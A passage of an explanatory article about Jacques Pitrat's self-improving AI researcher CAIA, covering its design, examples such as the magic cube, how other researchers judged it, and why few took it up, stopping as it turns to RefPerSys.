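# The reception and legacy of Jacques Pitrat's work on self-improving AI

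## What did Pitrat try to build, and what could CAIA do?

Jacques Pitrat (1934–2019) was a French computer scientist and the first person in France to do research in artificial intelligence. For about the last thirty years of his life he worked on CAIA, short for *Chercheur Artificiel en Intelligence Artificielle* (artificial researcher in artificial intelligence), a program meant to gradually take over its author's work. He began his career in an armaments laboratory in 1959. The tribute to him from the CNRS, France's national research organisation, dates the start of his thesis, on programs that prove theorems, to 1960. He defended it in 1966, joined the CNRS the next year, and retired at the age limit in 2000. According to Prade and Haton (2022), in *L’œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, he continued his research until his last months.

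### Why AI would have to help build AI

Pitrat explained his reason for building CAIA in his last book, *Artificial Beings* (2009). He was convinced that machines could become more intelligent than people, but he doubted that people could build such machines unaided, partly because the field had progressed so slowly. He argued that evolution fitted the human brain for hunting and raising children, that its working memory holds about seven items, and that people cannot observe most of what their brains do. If human intelligence was not enough, he reasoned, only AI itself could help.

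Pitrat therefore planned to "bootstrap" AI by having each version of a system help its author write the next. If the new version was better, it would give more help with the one after it. By Pitrat's count, CAIA had gone through about 1,500 versions between 1985 and the book. The decisive step would be an artificial AI researcher, because AI research is one of the tasks an intelligent system could do. Once complete, such a researcher could keep improving itself, and with it every field that uses AI, without human involvement.

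Pitrat's favourite precedent was the computer, because engineers designed the earliest machines by hand but could not design today's without computers. This supports his more modest claim that a tool can help to make its successor, but it doesn't show whether that help could ever grow enough to make humans unnecessary. In an article in the *Bulletin No 100* (2018) of AFIA, the French AI association, Pitrat wrote that success was not assured, since a bootstrap itself takes a great deal of human intelligence. It is also slow and hard to set up, so he recommended it only for extraordinarily complex problems.

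The same article traces the idea to a 1960 paper by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon on their General Problem Solver. The program compared the current state of a problem with the goal and used a table to find rules that would reduce the difference. A person had to draw up the table for each new family of problems. Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed that the program find the table itself. They never got this working and only simulated it by hand, but Pitrat thought their proposal already contained the essential idea.

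### Knowledge about knowledge

A program can help rewrite itself only if it can examine its own contents. Ordinary code is poorly suited to this because it mixes knowledge with instructions for using it. Pitrat therefore wanted to express as much as possible as declarative knowledge, meaning statements without instructions for use. His example was the French grammar rule that an article agrees in gender and number with its noun. The rule doesn't specify when or how to apply it, so a program could use it either to write a sentence or to correct one. Such statements are easier to create and change, but something has to turn them into procedures before a computer can run them.

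Pitrat used metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge, for that job. Porcheron (2022), in *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l’IA*, gives a simple example: if rule R1 has fewer conditions than rule R2, then R1 is easier to evaluate. This is an ordinary rule about rules, so a program can store it in the same format as the rest and, in principle, apply it to itself.

A program that can examine and change its own knowledge and behaviour is called reflective. CAIA was reflective in that it kept a record of which functions were running. Sabah (2022), in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*, explains that it could halt at any step, inspect its own state and resume as if nothing had happened, which let it detect that it was stuck in a loop. Pitrat called this ability a form of consciousness. In his book he warned that when he wrote that a program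 "thinks", he meant only that it processes data that help determine its next action.

Bootstrapping connects these ideas. Pitrat liked to illustrate it with hammers, since each generation of hammers helped to make better ones. Programmers know it from compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. To write a compiler in the language it will translate, they start with a small compiler, written in machine code, that handles only part of the language. They use that part to write a compiler for a larger part, translate it with the small compiler, and repeat until they have covered the whole language.

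Porcheron, whose thesis Pitrat supervised in the late 1980s, tried the same thing with rules. He wrote about 500 metarules for compiling a rule language, of which 100 produced a simpler starting language and 400 analysed and compiled the final one. They made the rule base of an industrial prototype run much faster than a conventional system did. Porcheron remembers Pitrat replying that this was very good, but that he must now apply the metarules to themselves. He did so with about forty of them. After compiling themselves, they ran slightly faster than the starting version, even though that version had the advantage of an execution order fixed by hand. This is a real, though small-scale, case of a system improving part of itself. It gained speed and a more declarative form, but the expertise in the metarules had still come from Porcheron.

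### From ALICE to CAIA

Pitrat took CAIA's field of research from the work of his student Jean-Louis Laurière. Laurière's ALICE, finished in 1976, was both a language for stating combinatorial problems and a program for solving them. The user wrote down the unknowns, their possible values and the constraints (the conditions a solution must meet). Timetables and sudoku can both be stated this way. ALICE then worked out what each constraint ruled out, chose a value for one unknown, and applied the constraints again. Specialised programs at the time each handled one class of problem, but ALICE could attempt any problem stated in its language.

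Pitrat's own system of the early 1980s, MACISTE, addressed a different problem. Expert systems applied rules gathered from human specialists, but they relied on an ordinary program, the "inference engine", to decide which rule to use when. Pitrat set about replacing the engine's instructions with rules for using rules. In *Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?*, Quinqueton (2022) recalls a 1986 lecture in which Pitrat proposed measuring such progress by the time it takes to halve the number of instructions left in a program, a half-life like that of radioactive isotopes. Pitrat's *Implementation of a reflective system* (1996) describes a version of MACISTE that compiled all its own knowledge and metaknowledge and could observe its own behaviour.

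The two lines of work merged around 2000, when Pitrat rebuilt ALICE inside MACISTE. He called the new solver MALICE, probably for "Meta-ALICE", and it later became the problem-solving part of CAIA. Despite the changes of name, Pitrat seems to have regarded the whole as one system that was continually rebuilt, since he dated CAIA's initial state to 1985, when he was presenting MACISTE. By 2018 CAIA had 14,000 rules, many of which it had created itself.

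CAIA consisted of five agents, meaning separate programs with a fixed job each. Lucas (2022), in *La prise en compte des symétries dans CAIA*, describes them as a hierarchy:

| Agent | Job | Position |
|---|---|---|
| MALICE | solves constraint problems | works under MONITOR |
| MONITOR | checks whether MALICE is advancing or going in circles, and chooses which unknown to try next | works under MANAGER |
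| MANAGER | allocates resources, proposes experiments, generates new problems | works under ADVISOR |
| ADVISOR | tests whether MANAGER is carrying out interesting tasks | oversees MANAGER |
| ZEUS | checks the other four and restarts MANAGER if necessary | cuts in through an interrupt |

MANAGER was responsible for most of the work that resembles research. In *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist*, Pitrat (2008) lists among MANAGER's tasks writing special-purpose programs, generating knowledge for MALICE, explaining why an elegant solution had not been found, and looking for anomalies in results.

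MALICE itself could work in more than one way. It could write a program that ran through the possibilities by brute force, or it could reason first and leave little or nothing to search. Sabah gives a case where the difference is extreme. The task is to find positive whole numbers m and n, both below 10^18, such that

4m + 3n² = 817,401,078,957,542,034.

Trying every permitted n would take up to 10^18 steps, or about a billion if the search uses the fact that n² cannot exceed the total. CAIA solved the problem in a few lines of reasoning. The total is even, so 3n² is even. This means n is even and n² is a multiple of 4. The left side must then be a multiple of 4, but the number on the right is not, so there is no solution, even if m and n can be any whole numbers. Sabah adds that such reasoning does not always save time and can take longer.

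### The magic cube

Lucas works through an example that shows the agents together. The task is to place the numbers 1 to 27, once each, in a cube of 27 cells so that fifteen planes of nine cells all have the same sum. Nine of the planes are flat slices, three in each direction, and the other six cut the cube diagonally. The numbers add up to 378, and three parallel slices cover every cell once, so each slice must sum to 378 / 3 = 126. The problem statement given to CAIA left this sum as one more unknown, called VAL.

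Before MALICE starts placing numbers, MANAGER looks for symmetries. A solved cube turned on its side is still the same solution, in another position. The cube has 48 geometric symmetries, counting reflections and the identity, which moves nothing. Because all 27 numbers differ, each solution has 48 distinct versions, and a solver that didn't use the symmetries would find every version separately.

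CAIA contained no separate program for finding symmetries. MANAGER turned the search into another constraint problem: find a one-to-one mapping of the unknowns onto themselves that leaves the set of constraints unchanged. It passed this to MALICE, by way of MONITOR, and MALICE solved it with the same knowledge that it used on everything else. (Pitrat's paper does not print the statement of this problem; the wording is Lucas's reconstruction.)

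The problem is hard because a symmetry can exchange constraints as well as unknowns. Suppose that V1 + V2 = V3, that V4 + V5 = V6, and that all six unknowns add up to more than 20. Exchanging V1 with V4, V2 with V5 and V3 with V6 is a symmetry that also exchanges the two equations. A program has to find a mapping of the unknowns and a matching one of the constraints.

For the cube MALICE found 47 symmetries, which is all 48 less the identity. One of them sends cell 1 to cell 9, cell 2 to cell 18 and cell 3 to cell 27: it gives the cube a quarter turn and swaps the top layer with the bottom. To remove the duplicates that this symmetry creates, MANAGER can add a single constraint,

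V1 < V9,

where V1 and V9 are the numbers in those cells. Any solution that breaks the rule has a symmetric copy that obeys it, so nothing of interest is lost. The same inequality also deals with every other symmetry that carries cell 1 to cell 9, and there are six in all. That kind of sharing is why fourteen added constraints were enough to break all 47.

MANAGER missed one symmetry that a person can find with a line of arithmetic. If every number V in a solution is replaced by 28 − V, so that 1 becomes 27, 2 becomes 26 and so on, the result is also a solution. Nine numbers that added up to 126 now add up to 9 × 28 − 126 = 126. MANAGER missed it because it searched for ways of exchanging the unknowns, and this symmetry changes their values instead. Lucas adds that showing each constraint to be unchanged requires knowing that VAL is 126, which the program had not yet established.

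The example is also favourable. As Pitrat explained in his article for AFIA, the search for symmetries is a constraint problem like the one it serves, so a single solver can handle both levels and no higher level is needed. Many problems about problem-solving are different. When CAIA had to find a method for choosing which intermediate results to keep, a good method was possible, but there was no way to prove it was the best. The machinery that worked well on the cube helped much less with this problem.

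### What CAIA did alone

Pitrat ran CAIA in what he called "lives". Each lasted more than three million seconds, a little over a month of continuous running on an ordinary PC, and he did not intervene or look at what was happening. By his account in *Artificial Beings*, during a life CAIA created and used methods for solving problems, made up new problems and chose which to keep. It experimented to see whether other methods would do better, analysed the results, and tried to find out why a method had failed to give a better solution. When a bug appeared, it located the faulty instructions, and if the bug had caused an endless loop, it broke out of the loop.

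Pitrat did the remaining work himself. He interpreted the analyses CAIA produced and corrected the bugs it located. He decided when a new step was due and what it should be, a role he called "leader of the bootstrap". He also chose the field and gave CAIA its problems in a formal language, which avoided the ambiguities of French or English. CAIA generated its own program code, roughly half a million lines of C, by translating declarative knowledge, but a good part of that knowledge was Pitrat's.

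Pitrat usually ended each of CAIA's lives after about a month. CAIA could have run longer, but by then he had more than enough ideas for improvements from its behaviour, and he preferred to make the changes and start a new life.

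## How did other researchers judge the results?

In 2008 Pitrat published the results of one of CAIA's lives in a research report from LIP6, his laboratory in Paris, and compared them with what human AI researchers had achieved. He built the system, ran the test and judged the outcome himself.

A comparison with people can show whether a result is good by the standards of the field, but not how much of it to credit to CAIA, because the program began each life with knowledge that Pitrat had written. To measure CAIA's own contribution, someone would have to let one version run for a month, keep only the changes it had made by itself, and test it before and after on problems new to it. Pitrat's habit of making his own changes after each life made such a test difficult.

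Several weeks of unattended work show that the system was robust, and Pitrat says in *Artificial Beings* that no bug ever stopped it. But he did not think that running alone was enough to make a system autonomous. He points out that a traffic light can work by itself for years, and says that an autonomous agent must also not be completely predictable.

Pitrat also judged MALICE, CAIA's problem solver, by an unusual standard, the elegance of its solutions. Quinqueton describes its "intelligent" mode as one that reaches an answer with a very small search tree (the branching record of choices tried), much as a person would. That standard makes it natural to compare MALICE with human researchers. Someone choosing a solver for practical work is more likely to ask how long it takes on a shared set of test problems, which the size of the tree doesn't determine.

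### One solution beside a human one

Quinqueton retells a comparison from Pitrat's blog that shows what elegance meant in practice. The problem is a puzzle by the writer Antoine de Saint-Exupéry. A box with whole-number sides is exactly as high as the diagonal of its base, and the area of the base is 311,850 times an unknown prime number. How high is the box? If A and B are the sides of the base, C is the height and P is the prime, then

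A × B = 311,850 × P

A² + B² = C².

CAIA first found that exchanging A and B changes nothing, and added the constraint B ≤ A to avoid finding each solution twice. It then considered two cases, one where A and B are both even and one where only one of them is. If both are even, their product is a multiple of 4. For the other case, CAIA used the fact that the square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. The square of the even side must then be a multiple of 8, which makes that side a multiple of 4. So A × B is a multiple of 4 in both cases. Since 311,850 is not, P must be even, and the only even prime is 2.

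This leaves A × B = 623,700. CAIA tried all 90 pairs of factors that fitted one of its cases and checked whether A² + B² was a perfect square. Two pairs passed: 825 and 756, which give a height of 1,119, and 1,155 and 540, which give 1,275.

The human solution, from the French puzzle site Diophante, is shorter and needs no division into cases. It introduces three new numbers, M, N and D, such that

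A = D(N² − M²), B = 2DMN, C = D(M² + N²).

Substituting these into the first equation again gives P = 2, and then

M × N × (N − M) × (N + M) × D² = 311,850,

so D must divide 45 and few possibilities remain.

Pitrat thought CAIA's version was clearer. Quinqueton largely agrees, because the human proof uses quantities invented only for the proof. One step in the human proof, as Quinqueton gives it, also supports their view. It relies on the claim that one of M and N must be odd and the other even because they have no common factor, but two odd numbers can also have no common factor. If A is 756 and B is 825, M and N are 11 and 25. The proof works if one first chooses the correct side to call A, which the reader has to work out.

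CAIA also numbered constraints as it derived them and, before presenting its solution, removed those the answer didn't need. The ones it kept included numbers 22, 34 and 39. The example is good evidence that CAIA could produce an argument worth reading, but Pitrat selected it, so it is weak evidence of how often CAIA did so.

### 230 families of problems

An employee of Yseop, which sells report-writing software, made a much broader claim in an undated blog post about a Paris seminar he attended with the company's founder, Alain Kaeser. He wrote that CAIA could solve 230 families of problems and was "usually better than dedicated algorithms". He named no algorithms or problems and gave no running times. The figure may well have come from Pitrat's talk, but the post is only a listener's report. Pitrat had taught both men, and the employee credited him with opening the way to a technique that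 Yseop uses in its product.

According to the post, whenever Pitrat added a new problem to the collection, he added rules, mostly metarules, until CAIA could solve it and still solve the old ones. This is a sensible way to build a general solver, and keeping hundreds of problem families working together is an achievement. But because Pitrat had adjusted the system to the problems being counted, its success on them doesn't show how it would do on a family he hadn't worked on.

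Yseop says that CAIA had programmed about 15% of its modules. CAIA generated all its own C code by translating every rule, whoever had written it, so the 15% probably counts only modules whose content it had worked out for itself. If so, most of the knowledge was still Pitrat's. The figure also doesn't measure how much these modules contributed to performance, since a single good metarule could matter more than dozens of routine ones.

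### A trial by other programmers

Basile Starynkevitch, a software engineer who had taken part in the meetings of Pitrat's team, received a copy of CAIA's code from him in February 2016. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti (2021) report in *Le projet RefPerSys, un successeur potentiel du système Caia de Jacques Pitrat* that compiling it took almost seven minutes on a modern computer, after Starynkevitch had written a small program to repair one generated file. CAIA then started and could list its rules and translate them into C again. It regenerated the files for its editing module in 40 milliseconds, and by their account it could rebuild all its C code in half an hour.

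This is valuable support for one of Pitrat's central claims, because people other than Pitrat saw the program produce part of its own code. They could not check the claim about autonomous research in the same way. A comment in the code, presumably by Pitrat, explains which command starts a life of CAIA, then warns that nobody must use it because he had left many modifications unfinished.

Starynkevitch and Chakravarti also write that Picat, a programming language with built-in constraint solving, solves far fewer problems than CAIA. They give the sizes of the two programs, about 87,000 and roughly 500,000 lines of code, but these have no bearing on the claim. The claim is hard to interpret because the number of problems Picat can solve depends on what its users write in it. A fair test would give both systems the same problems and record which ones each solved and how quickly.

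They used a standard tool to estimate CAIA's cost from its number of lines, and the result was 137 person-years of work and 18.5 million dollars. The calculation assumes that people write code by hand, but nobody wrote CAIA's C code that way, so ordinary measures of software like this one fit CAIA badly.

### More than a problem solver?

Most published judgements of CAIA come from a 2022 memorial issue of the *Revue Ouverte d'Intelligence Artificielle*, a French AI journal. Its editors, Baron and Grandbastien (2022), both former members of Pitrat's team, present it in *Introduction (EN)* as an extension of a day of tributes. The reviewers they thank include Jean-Paul Haton, Jean-Yves Lucas and Gérard Sabah, who also wrote for the issue. Harsh criticism is unlikely in a tribute, so the reservations that do appear deserve attention.

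The clearest judgment comes from Prade and Haton, who stress that they were neither Pitrat's students nor his disciples. They quote his hope that CAIA would one day carry on AI research without him, then warn readers not to misunderstand it. They write that CAIA seems closer to a super-ALICE than to a human brain. By comparing it to ALICE, Laurière's solver, they place CAIA in a respectable line of work but deny that it had come near general intelligence.

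CAIA's results support this verdict, since the magic cube and the Saint-Exupéry box are both constraint problems. In *Artificial Beings*, Pitrat explains that he gave CAIA only constraint problems at first, was adding arithmetic at the time of writing, and expected other domains to follow. He also describes the completely autonomous researcher as still very far away. He therefore disagreed with Prade and Haton more about where the approach could lead than about how much CAIA had achieved.

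They are equally restrained about CAIA's "consciousness", which they take to mean only its ability to examine its own workings and learn from its failures. Sabah is more sympathetic. He had spent years on the subject and co-directed a working group on machine consciousness at the Académie des technologies, to which Pitrat also belonged.

Sabah approached the question through language-processing programs. In his example, a text states that Jean writes "x" in place of "o", then quotes Jean's letter: "nxus viendrxns demain" ("nous viendrons demain", we will come tomorrow). A program that always analyses words the same way will fail on the letter. To read it, a program must first understand the sentence about Jean's spelling and change its own procedure. Sabah argues that no designer can foresee every such case, so a system that really understands language must be able to evaluate and modify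 its own programs. He calls this ability reflexive consciousness, and he thinks a machine with some features of human consciousness is within reach of research.

He separates it from three other things for which French uses the same word: being awake, being aware of a particular piece of information, and having a moral conscience. CAIA also had something like a moral conscience in Pitrat's sense, since it judged whether its results were good or poor and whether a problem it had invented was worth keeping.

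Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary, since Prade and Haton accept that CAIA examined itself and Pitrat did not claim that it felt anything. He admits in his book that he never understood how a program could represent qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

In his book, Pitrat also makes a claim about performance that an experiment could check. He says that he did not set out to make CAIA conscious. He looked for mechanisms of consciousness only once the system was successful, and concluded that those he found had been necessary for its success. One could test this by running two copies of CAIA on the same problems, with self-observation switched off in one of them. Sabah notes that artificial systems are easy to copy, and that copies with clearly identifiable differences would be useful for a similar purpose, comparing ways of learning.

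### One reader and no objections

Lucas gives a rare view of how a specialist read Pitrat's work before publication. Around 2000 Pitrat asked him to review a paper on MALICE. Lucas was well qualified, having written his thesis under Laurière and built a solver that borrowed many of ALICE's ideas. He had also taken Pitrat's course on metaknowledge, and ten years after his thesis he still felt a little like Pitrat's student. He recalls that he could hardly see himself criticising the paper, though he knew a review should be demanding. In the end he had one technical question.

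Lucas found the treatment of symmetries new, simple and elegant, and two decades later he still considered it ahead of other work in many respects. Most of the symmetry studies he cites appeared after 2000, which gives some support to his case for its originality, but he does not compare its results with theirs. Pitrat's later paper on CAIA leaves out the statement of the symmetry-search problem, so Lucas had to assume that MALICE's language had some way to replace one unknown with another inside a constraint. Another programmer would have had to guess at the same point, and might have built something different.

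### Pitrat's case against the referees

Baron and Grandbastien report that Pitrat himself asked how a researcher could publish results about software that improves itself over several years, and how anyone could assess them. A paper normally describes a fixed system, but CAIA kept changing, so any published result soon applied only to a version that Pitrat no longer used.

He also objected to the way conferences choose papers. In his 1990 book on metaknowledge, he called the usual method "conjunctive", after the logical "and", because every referee must approve a paper. He believed this worked against originality and risk. He preferred a "disjunctive" method, after the logical "or", in which one referee's approval is enough.

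To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose three referees decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of liking a solid, conventional paper but only a 30% chance of liking a strange and original one.

| Paper | Chance that one referee approves | All three must approve | One is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 80% | 51% | 99% |
| Original | 30% | 3% | 66% |
| Weak | 10% | 0.1% | 27% |

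The conventional paper is about nineteen times as likely to get in as the original one under the conjunctive rule, but only one and a half times as likely under the disjunctive rule. However, more than a quarter of weak papers also get in under the disjunctive rule, as the last row shows. That could be acceptable in a field that advances through rare new ideas, provided that somebody sorts the good papers from the bad ones afterwards.

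This sorting was the difficult part for CAIA. Under Pitrat's proposal, an unusual project would need to convince only one competent reader instead of winning a consensus. Lucas was such a reader, and he judged the ideas in the paper to be good. Judging ideas is a referee's proper job, but neither Lucas nor ten more referees could have told from the paper whether other people would get the same results from the program. Publication does help replication indirectly, since researchers only try to repeat work they have heard of.

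Other researchers could have said little about CAIA, Pitrat's own system, for the same reason that he limited his discussion of EURISKO. In *Artificial Beings* he calls EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering new rules of thumb, one of the most impressive systems with abilities related to consciousness. But he does not discuss it as fully as he would like, because he could not examine the program in detail or experiment with it. He says that a paper or even a book gives only a general idea of such a system, and that an accurate account would take thousands of pages. He concludes that only a system's author can describe it accurately, so he takes most of his examples from CAIA.

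Although CAIA kept changing, other researchers could still have tried to replicate Pitrat's results if he had saved one version with its problems and starting knowledge, published the record of a run, and let someone else repeat it. This would have been inexpensive, since a run needed only an ordinary PC. It would also have suited his conviction that AI is an experimental science in which researchers must test every new idea with a program, a conviction Baron and Grandbastien describe as essential to him. But he would have had to hand over the program, and for most of the years he worked on CAIA, he did not share its code with students or colleagues.

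## Why did so few others take up CAIA?

Nobody else could work on CAIA while Pitrat kept the code to himself. He gave Starynkevitch a copy in February 2016, but the only project that set out to succeed CAIA has since had just a handful of volunteers. Former colleagues and outside observers have blamed Pitrat's way of working, the demands of research careers, a lack of money and changes in AI. Some of these causes kept people away while he was building the system, and others mattered mainly after he shared the code.

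### One man's system

The bluntest criticism comes from the wiki of TUNES, a volunteer project to design a reflective computing system. An undated page, *Jacques Pitrat*, describes MACISTE, CAIA's predecessor, as "undocumented and mostly unusable by anyone but him". The writer adds that Pitrat had been bootstrapping it for about twenty years, which probably dates the comment to the early 2000s. The writer is otherwise sympathetic, recommending Pitrat's book on metaknowledge and regretting that he never pushed his ideas harder in the academic world.

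In 1996 Pitrat published a twelve-page report in English on how he had implemented MACISTE, and he later wrote a book and a blog about CAIA, so "undocumented" is too strong if it means that he explained nothing. But someone who wants to run a program also needs to know its commands and file formats. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti report that Pitrat described the format of CAIA's data files only in handwritten notebooks, which Starynkevitch glimpsed. Some commands had short comments, but the two programmers still found it difficult to connect CAIA's output with the ideas in Pitrat's publications. In this practical sense, the criticism that MACISTE was undocumented also fits CAIA.

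Starynkevitch and his co-authors attribute Pitrat's reluctance to share CAIA's code to modesty and to his not wanting to lose time documenting the program or making it run on other people's machines. Starynkevitch met Pitrat regularly, so he was well placed to know, but modesty is a friend's interpretation of the motive. The wish to save time is easier to confirm, because the program never had a graphical interface.

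Pitrat also avoided other people's software. He disliked "black boxes", components whose workings a system cannot inspect, and he had found it laborious to move his programs from one computer to another. CAIA therefore relied on little more than a C compiler and an operating system. This helped him move it from a Sun workstation to a PC and then to a Mac, but made it unpleasant for anyone else to use. For example, Starynkevitch and Chakravarti note that a standard library that completes half-typed words would have let Pitrat use longer, more readable names without slowing down his typing.

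### Half a million lines of generated code

CAIA's C code, spread over 3,834 files, was generated from its rules. Programmers normally maintain a program by editing source code that other programmers wrote, which they can usually read.

One set of rules, which starts the C compiler, is fewer than twenty lines in Pitrat's own notation. The C version is about 200 lines and has some fifty variables, most with names like V50 and V51. Where a rule tests whether a value is unknown, the C code checks whether a variable equals −100,000,001, which CAIA used to mean "unknown". A reader would have to work out such conventions one at a time.

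Editing the C code directly would achieve little, because CAIA would overwrite the change when it next regenerated the file. A lasting change had to be made in the rules, but CAIA kept its knowledge, including its rules, in 5,976 binary files rather than in text. To see or alter a rule, a user had to start CAIA and type terse commands into its editor.

Starynkevitch met this obstacle when he tried to make a tiny change. The compiling rules gave each new piece of loadable code Apple's file ending, ".dylib", and he wanted the Linux one, ".so". After several hours, he still had not managed it. Few outsiders could have been better prepared, since he had written a thesis on metaknowledge and Pitrat had explained the code to him in person.

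Starynkevitch put the code on GitHub, with Pitrat's spoken permission, under the GNU General Public License, which allows anyone to run, study, change and redistribute a program. He released it between 24 February 2016, the date on the main folder, and 6 March 2020, when he showed an audience at the tribute day for Pitrat how to download and start it (Starynkevitch, 2020, *From CAIA to RefPerSys*). Given the folder's date, the release probably leaves out the work of Pitrat's last three and a half years.

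The release opened up CAIA, which Pitrat had developed as a closed system, but did not make it easy to change. Starynkevitch's slides quote a common definition of source code as the form of a program that a programmer would prefer to modify. By that definition, CAIA's source is its rules, and anyone who downloads them still needs CAIA to read them.

### Students with their own systems

Even if a program is hard to read, people trained by its author can continue work on it after his death. Baron and Grandbastien list all 70 theses that Pitrat supervised. He traced CAIA's beginnings to 1985, and his students defended 29 of the theses between that year and 2002. None of those 29 theses has MACISTE, MALICE or CAIA in its title.

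Many of the thesis titles name a system that the student built instead. Sylvie Kornman's SADE (1993) was a reflective system for monitoring, and Nathalie Guin's SYRCLAD (1997) reformulated and classified problems in order to solve them. One of the last two theses, by Tristan Pannérec in 2002, came close to CAIA's subject with a general system that used metaknowledge to control how it solved assignment problems. If each of the 29 theses took three years, Pitrat's students spent almost ninety years on related ideas, but in separate programs. They tested his ideas in more fields than one shared program could have covered, but this left nobody with years of experience working on CAIA.

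Pitrat also made it a principle never to co-author papers with his doctoral students, so that they could publish their work alone. The rule was generous, because it left no doubt about who deserved the credit, but it also meant that no student built a reputation on Pitrat's program, which would have given them a personal reason to keep it going. The principle can't explain much by itself, though, since he could have shared the code without sharing authorship.

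Timing was probably a bigger obstacle. Pitrat retired just as he was combining MACISTE with his new solver, and the team's annual colloquium, held since 1974, met for the last time in 2001. By then he had also lost several of the people best placed to continue the work. Laurière had left for the private sector in 1988, Martial Vivet had died in 1999, and Jean-Marc Fouet had died in 2000. Fouet's 1987 thesis was about using knowledge to improve the use of knowledge, which is close to the central idea of CAIA.

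In October 2015 Pitrat wrote on his blog that he had worked in AI for 55 years, did not have another 55 years to finish the work, and hoped that other researchers would continue this "extremely difficult task". He handed over the code four months later, when he was 81.

### Time and money

Pitrat's own explanation, as Baron and Grandbastien report it, was that a system like CAIA needs at least half of a researcher's time for many years, which careers in public research no longer allow. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti make a similar complaint about European collaborative projects, which tend to require a working demonstration within months.

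This is a convincing reason for an established researcher to stay away. Someone who joined CAIA would have spent a long time learning the system before producing anything publishable, and the results would have been hard to separate from Pitrat's. It explains less well why doctoral students stayed away, since they can spend several years on one program and, in Pitrat's team, often did.

Even Pitrat's ideas took time to absorb. Jean-Luc Dormoy joined the team's meetings in the 1980s while preparing a thesis at EDF, the French electricity company. In *La collaboration d'EDF avec l'équipe Pitrat, des années 1980 à 2000*, Dormoy (2022) admits that he couldn't follow Pitrat's first talks and that fitting into the team scientifically took considerable effort. He remembers that the French AI community admired Pitrat but was also slightly afraid of him.

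Dormoy later arranged much of the team's support from EDF. In 1989 he helped start an AI seminar run by EDF, IBM and Renault, which invited speakers from around the world and attracted up to 250 people. After 1996 EDF paid for a successor, held about once a month with Pitrat's laboratory, and also supported the annual three-day colloquium on the island of Berder. In return, the company received the team's publications and latest results. It did not demand immediate applications, and the team kept control of the colloquium's agenda.

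Dormoy calls the sums modest and asks who will pay for research on big questions when most money goes to small ones. By his account, EDF's support went to meetings, visiting speakers and discussion. This could spread Pitrat's ideas, but it did not pay for programmers to document CAIA or make it usable by others. Dormoy adds that Pitrat spent far more time on research than on looking for funds.

Pitrat needed little money, since CAIA ran on an ordinary computer. A larger budget would have helped only if he had been willing to hire a team and share the code with it. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti write that he was convinced such software requires years of work, alone or in a small, motivated group. They also cite the software engineer Fred Brooks, who observed that adding people to a software project often delays it because the effort of communication grows with the square of their number. Five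 people form 10 pairs who need to keep each other informed, and twenty people form 190. Working alone was therefore a defensible way to build CAIA, although it left the project dependent on one person's health and memory.

### A field with other interests

Prade and Haton describe how Pitrat's work diverged from much of AI research. From the 1980s, and still more in the 1990s, researchers specialised in narrower and more technical topics and developed new formal frameworks for representing knowledge. Pitrat had the mathematical training to produce formal theories of reasoning, but he preferred to program his ideas directly and experiment with them. A young researcher could publish a result about one well-defined kind of reasoning without first mastering a huge program, as work on CAIA required.

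Industry lost interest during the same period. Dormoy recalls that the seminar with IBM and Renault weakened as AI's commercial reputation declined. In the 2010s most of the field turned to neural networks trained on large amounts of data. AlphaGo, which was built on such networks, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, within weeks of Starynkevitch receiving CAIA's code. Fewer outsiders were looking for methods like Pitrat's hand-written rules by the time they could examine them.

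Dormoy's slides for the 2020 tribute day, *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat*, show how this affected funding. Under next steps to finance, he marks improvements to machine learning and research on common sense "Ok". He lists bootstrapping and consciousness separately, as fundamental subjects still to explore. But fashion explains only part of CAIA's isolation, because Pitrat's own students and colleagues were interested in metaknowledge throughout the 1980s and 1990s and did not work on his program either.

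Outsiders may also have doubted that the approach would work beyond constraint problems. Even Sabah (2020), a sympathetic colleague, describes CAIA in *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat* as a general system for problems stated as constraints. MACISTE had a somewhat wider scope. In an abstract quoted by Prade and Haton, Pitrat says he had used it to define metaknowledge for a general theorem prover as well as a general problem solver. But both tasks are formal, so a program can work from exact statements.

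Messier subjects would have required far more knowledge. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti list things that CAIA seemed to know little or nothing about, including databases, parallel programming and Web technologies. They estimate that writing this knowledge down takes thousands of pages even for human readers, who need less precision than a machine does. If people must supply all of it as rules, each new subject adds more work. Pitrat was counting on CAIA to gradually take over that work. Nobody independently tested whether it could, so the doubt justifies caution about the approach but doesn't prove that it had reached its limit.

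### The comparison with Soar

Comparing CAIA with Soar, an American system that Prade and Haton consider close in spirit to Pitrat's, helps to separate some of these explanations. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the 1980s as a general architecture for intelligence. It uses if-then rules to choose its next action. When the rules do not settle the choice, Soar creates a subgoal to settle it, and it can store the answer as a new rule so that it does not get stuck in the same way again.

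Researchers at several universities have used Soar for decades, despite the same changes in AI that affected CAIA. A general symbolic system could therefore keep a community even when most of the field had turned to other approaches. Soar's code is freely available, so Pitrat's secrecy may have been the decisive difference.

But Soar had other advantages. Its three creators published together, their students worked on the same system, and newcomers had a manual and regular workshops. Researchers also used it as a theory of human thinking and to control simulated pilots in military training, so people had reasons to learn it even if they did not share its creators' final goal. The comparison suggests that open code helps when there are also people to explain it and uses that justify the effort, but it does not show what open code would have achieved alone. The project that Starynkevitch started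 as a successor to CAIA is better evidence of that, because it has been open for years without most of Soar's other advantages.

### RefPerSys

Starynkevitch began RefPerSys, short for Reflexive Persistent System, in 2019. Its team consists of Starynkevitch near Paris, Abhishek Chakravarti in Kolkata, Nimesh Neema, and Niklas Rosencrantz in Stockholm. When Starynkevitch and Chakravarti wrote about the project in 2021, they had never met and were working on it in their free time.

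The stated aims of RefPerSys vary in ambition. Starynkevitch, Chakravarti and Neema (2024), in *Development and Architecture of REFPERSYS*, present it as a way to experiment with goals of artificial general intelligence inspired by Pitrat. A 2022 description for the free-software conference FOSDEM gives a more practical aim, that it should become a declarative programming language and a sophisticated tool for building expert systems. The long-term plan, as with CAIA, is for the system to generate all its own code.

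The design departs from CAIA in ways that answer many of the problems Starynkevitch had met:

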